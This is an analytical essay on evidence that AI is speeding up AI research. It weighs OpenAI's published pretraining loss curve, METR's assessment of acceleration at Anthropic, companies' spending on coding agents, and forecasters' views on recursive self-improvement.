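Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants AI companies to adopt loss as a common measure of progress, and thought this goal justified showing competitors where OpenAI stands. Cotra and Denain, working with Cunningham, estimated that loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since, which means that perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

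The usual summary, that loss is falling seven times faster, is less precise than it sounds because the earlier slope is so close to zero. An earlier slope of 0.039 would make the ratio four, and a slope of 0.016 would make it about ten. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

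The losses of individual models show a less dramatic change than the two fitted lines. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. But GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, so the first part of the drop returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached by spending more on training.

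Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the curve may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the code equally well. That would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the break, but a tokenizer change in 2024 couldn't make the loss fall in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

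### Larger runs, delayed work or AI researchers

Larger training runs could explain much of the drop. The fitted line falls by about 0.12 nats between February and mid-November. Suppose the reducible loss on OpenAI's code was 1 nat in February, a figure invented for illustration. With unchanged methods, producing the drop would then take 2.3 times as much training compute if the scaling-law exponent were 0.15, and 13 times as much if it were 0.05. If the reducible loss was only 0.5 nats, it would take 6 and 240 times as much, respectively.

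OpenAI's training runs seem to have grown by roughly the smaller of these factors. Our World in Data's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute is about 3 to 12 times what Epoch AI's figures imply for GPT-4.5 at 25% utilization, although some of Astra's compute may have gone to reinforcement learning. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so the increase over the models of late 2025 was probably larger.

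OpenAI plotted loss against release dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would largely settle what drove the improvement. If the new models lay on the old models' curve, more compute would account for all of it, and if they lay below the curve, better methods or data also helped.

Even then, the better methods might not have come from AI. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the drop mostly reflects human work that arrived late. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply these methods in several larger runs in quick succession, using compute it had not previously put into pretraining.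 gw estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-6.2 five to six months after Spud, well before releasing it in November. That gap fits the account, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

gw does not claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. The numbers are compatible with it. Spreading the decline since February over the two preceding years as well gives about 0.06 a year, less than half the recent slope. This is still faster than 0.022, but that earlier average already includes the two years in which OpenAI was stuck.

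The timing also makes AI a less likely cause of the first part of the drop. Researchers have to choose the methods for a run before it starts, so the methods in a model from March 2026 date mostly from 2025, when AI agents were doing much less research. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference rose 100-fold in the six months before July 2026, after the loss had started to fall. AI could have contributed a lot more to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI probably pretrained during the summer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of better training algorithms, with AI's help, as early as 2027.

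The cost of sustaining the fall in loss depends on which explanation is right. A gain from larger runs lasts only as long as the company can keep paying for even larger ones. Applying delayed research lets loss fall faster than spending rises, but only until the company has used up the backlog. If AI is finding the better methods, the fall could continue on a fixed number of chips. The recent slope has lasted less than a year, and all three explanations predict a steep fall over that time, so the slope alone can't show which one is right.

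### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in capabilities

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the view that OpenAI was partly catching up on pretraining it had put off. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the slopes aren't directly comparable.

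One of Kaplan's reservations about loss is that reinforcement learning greatly improved capability at Anthropic but barely changed loss. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, but capability scores of 127 and 149. By the earlier conversion, in which 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in training compute, that 22-point difference corresponds to about a 30-fold increase.

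The reservation matters because Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits for loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the pause to find better ways to train. A company that did this would end the pause with a backlog of methods and unused compute. If gw is right, OpenAI's curve shows how quickly loss can fall once a company uses up such a backlog.

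A sudden improvement in pretraining should also make models better at tasks. Yet neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December 5 note, which they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. The indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by using its tokens better even if its loss hardly changes. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens in different proportions over time.

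For example, suppose capability rises 14 points a year throughout. Before 2026, better use of tokens contributes 12 of these points and pretraining contributes 2. Afterward, better use of tokens contributes 6 and pretraining contributes 8. If loss falls in proportion to pretraining's contribution, it falls four times as fast after the change, while the capability index keeps rising at the same rate.

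The index's history partly supports this. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Progress sped up at around that time on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models have less chance to benefit from longer work. If the METR researchers are right, tests that tightly restrict a model's output should show faster progress in 2026 than the general indexes.

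On this reading, overall progress at OpenAI has not sped up in 2026, though much of it now comes from pretraining instead of reinforcement learning. The company's spending on compute kept growing roughly threefold a year, so by the broader measure, progress only kept pace with spending.

### METR's three months at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent three months inside the company and interviewed staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also gave them data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

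METR's team concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. If AI accounts for over half of the extra progress, it has made Anthropic's progress at least 1.33 times as fast as it would otherwise be on the central estimate, and at least 1.13 times as fast at the low end of the range. The team also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

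Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would bear most directly on whether compute limits recursive self-improvement. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

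The public part of the case relies largely on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on it. Released models alone give a weaker result. Mowshowitz says that an Anthropic system card had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

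dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a single jump followed by a steeper slope also fits well. The jump comes with Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's previous largest, Opus. After it, progress is 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's researchers reject the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay's version agrees with them on that. But part of the apparent doubling would then come from the decision to train a larger model, which costs more and which Anthropic cannot repeat every few months.

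A more serious challenge comes from a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a series of forum comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and the change looks much the same, with a sudden shift in slope and roughly steady progress before and after. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

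Each company has sped up only once, by about twofold. If AI research had doubled the pace again on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. The single doubling is a good but not decisive reason to doubt that AI caused the speedup. METR had separate data on reinforcement learning and its compute, which should have helped it recognize a delayed gain from reasoning models, and it still credited AI with most of the change. Outsiders cannot judge how well it ruled out a delay.

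### How much of the doubling chips could explain

A rough calculation shows how much of Anthropic's progress came from sources other than compute. It assumes that the company's training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, about as fast as its spending on compute. By the same conversion as before, this growth would add 9 points a year to the index. If the index was rising by 15 points a year before the acceleration, methods and data contributed the other 6, equivalent to making training 2.5 times as efficient each year. At 29 points a year, they contribute 20, equivalent to a 22-fold gain in efficiency each year.

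For chips to explain the whole acceleration instead, Anthropic's training compute would have had to grow about 34-fold in a year, and the company's total compute did not grow that much. But the compute for reinforcement learning could have grown that fast if it started from a low level, and it may have raised the scores more per FLOP than pretraining does. This kind of gain ends once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, because its compute can then grow only as fast as the budget.

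Progress at Anthropic has therefore probably risen faster than its research spending over the past year. This doesn't show that the loop would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly. The doubled pace also doesn't show whether each further point on the index increases research effort by the 15% that the loop would need.

The result is also weak evidence on whether labor can replace experiments. Suppose the growth model gives labor and compute equal weights, compute is fixed, and the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort. Speeding progress up by a third would then take about 1.8 times the research labor at σ = 1 and twice the labor at σ = 0.5. Nobody can measure AI's labor precisely enough to tell these apart. The difference becomes obvious only as the speed-up nears 2, the ceiling at σ = 0.5. A 1.9-fold speed-up takes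 3.6 times the labor at σ = 1 and 19 times at σ = 0.5.

METR's failure to find a bottleneck is therefore to be expected at this stage, even if a low ceiling exists. A speed-up of three or four times from AI labor alone would be much stronger evidence against a low ceiling. It would also help to know how much more AI labor the company needed for each further increase in speed.

### What the companies spend on AI researchers

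AI labor has become a considerable expense at OpenAI, according to company figures reported by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026, and more than $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. At the $150 an hour that METR used in its speedrun study, a person's eight-hour day costs $1,200, about a sixth of the August figure. For $7,000, one could also rent an H100 for 3,500 hours.

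The increase shows that these researchers find agents worth using, but not that their research sped up sevenfold. Someone who starts running agents overnight may spend several times as much for a modest gain. Progress very likely rose less than sevenfold, in which case each unit of progress took more inference than before. The total cost per unit could still have fallen, because progress also requires spending on salaries and experiments, and the agents may have saved on both.

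Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold, so it must have started below 1%. If it went from 0.1% to 10%, agents displaced only about a tenth of the compute available for everything else. OpenAI would gain if the agents made the remaining compute at least 11% more productive. Another tenfold rise from there would leave nothing for experiments, so coding inference can't keep growing this fast for long unless the total budget grows with it.

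Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If people's time were the only limit and the work Claude leads took none of it, handing over 26% of the work would make research about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people still have to check its work. But an experiment needs the same number of chips whether Claude or a person leads it, so if compute is the limit, Claude's share could approach 100% with little further gain in speed.

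Mowshowitz notes that the forecaster Benjamin Todd, extrapolating the trend, expects Claude to lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and finds nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast does not include an estimate of how fast the research would go.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is even harder to turn into a rate of progress. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that it implies a more than twofold gain for each researcher from coding agents alone. If a researcher spent half their time coding and half on other work that had to grow in proportion to the code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill all of their time. An eightfold increase therefore means that the two kinds of work are at least partly interchangeable. If they substitute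 for each other as labor and compute do at σ = 1, eight times the code would multiply a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Kwa's argument assumes that the additional code is about as useful as the old, but when code is easier to produce, a company may try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. METR has warned that code production is hard to relate to research productivity. Kwa's estimate also covers only the researcher and leaves out the chips that run the code.

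Staff surveys are also a poor guide to the pace of research. When Anthropic asked 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a company staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Google DeepMind seems to be a counterexample, since it reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment, which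 suggests that progress rose with spending.

If AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress, coding was not what held the company back. Compute may have been, but the high share of changes that needed a person suggests that human attention was scarce too. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October report and his remark could both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn or if it had been helping to maintain a steady pace. The report deserves more weight than the remark because it was backed by figures.

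### How forecasters read the record

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Largely because of evidence like this, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then the best experts in every field by 2030. His essay cites the reports from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic, but his main argument is based on progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

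Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. Researchers can measure whether an idea works, they don't need a deep theory of why, and many advances combine existing ideas. Patel cites the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already identified attention, its main component, as a way to move information across long texts.

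Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a good measure and obtaining the data to improve on it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that loss on unseen text is already such a measure for pretraining. Other measures could include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel's experiments with Han suggest that improvements in pretraining data have come mainly from better filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work, so AI could take it over without help from experts in every other field.

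These replies are fairly convincing on whether AI can measure its progress, but they omit the cost of each measurement. Checking a proof by computer costs very little, while measuring the loss of a new method requires training a model with it. Patel's own tests of old and new data and methods cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps up to $100,000, and no run was larger than 10¹⁹ FLOP. An AI that searched through training methods as freely as it searches through proofs would quickly run out of chips.

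Patel also expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which are about six years apart. At the historical rate of 4.3-fold a year, training compute grows about 6,000-fold in six years. No company could add that many chips in one year, so nearly all of the progress would have to come from software efficiency gains that don't need larger training runs.

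This is also the main disagreement between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil describes a loop in which AI improves, by many orders of magnitude, how efficiently it uses a fixed amount of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years and considers the evidence too weak for a higher figure. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. For full automation, Erdil's median date is 2040, while Kokotajlo considers 2027 slightly more likely than not.

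Under Erdil's position, AI can still improve if the software loop fizzles out, but the pace will depend on how quickly companies can add chips and data. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove many of the limits that now make AI expensive to improve, including its need for large amounts of data to learn something. Both would presumably change their estimates if a company made rapid progress for a year or two without adding compute. The public record from OpenAI and Anthropic can't show this, because both companies have been adding chips all along.

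In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions whether AI is close to automating research. Extrapolated benchmark scores suggest that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length implied by OpenAI's data on real work inside the company and 177 times the length implied by Google's, so those data imply lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps are smaller but still 33 and 41 times.

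The comparison has weak points, some of which Naam discusses. Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and it has published less data of this kind. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as written, which would count as failures. Still, the data come from the setting that matters for the self-improvement loop. In these data, the main limit is AI's reliability, so more chips would help only a little. Unreliable agents also make research more expensive, because a mistake early in a long experiment can waste all the chip time that follows.

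Nathan Lambert, who builds and writes about language models, expects engineering to get much easier without an intelligence explosion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. This would make experiments far easier to run, and good ideas would become more valuable than skill in implementing them. But Lambert does not expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in kind. An earlier essay, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), suggests that the anxious and competitive culture around the leading companies makes people there quick to see danger in thousands of productive agents.

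Lambert's forecast fits a self-improvement loop limited by cost quite well, even though it is not based on such a limit. Once writing and running an experiment takes almost no human effort, a company can queue far more experiments than its chips can run, and the scarce resources are good ideas and compute.
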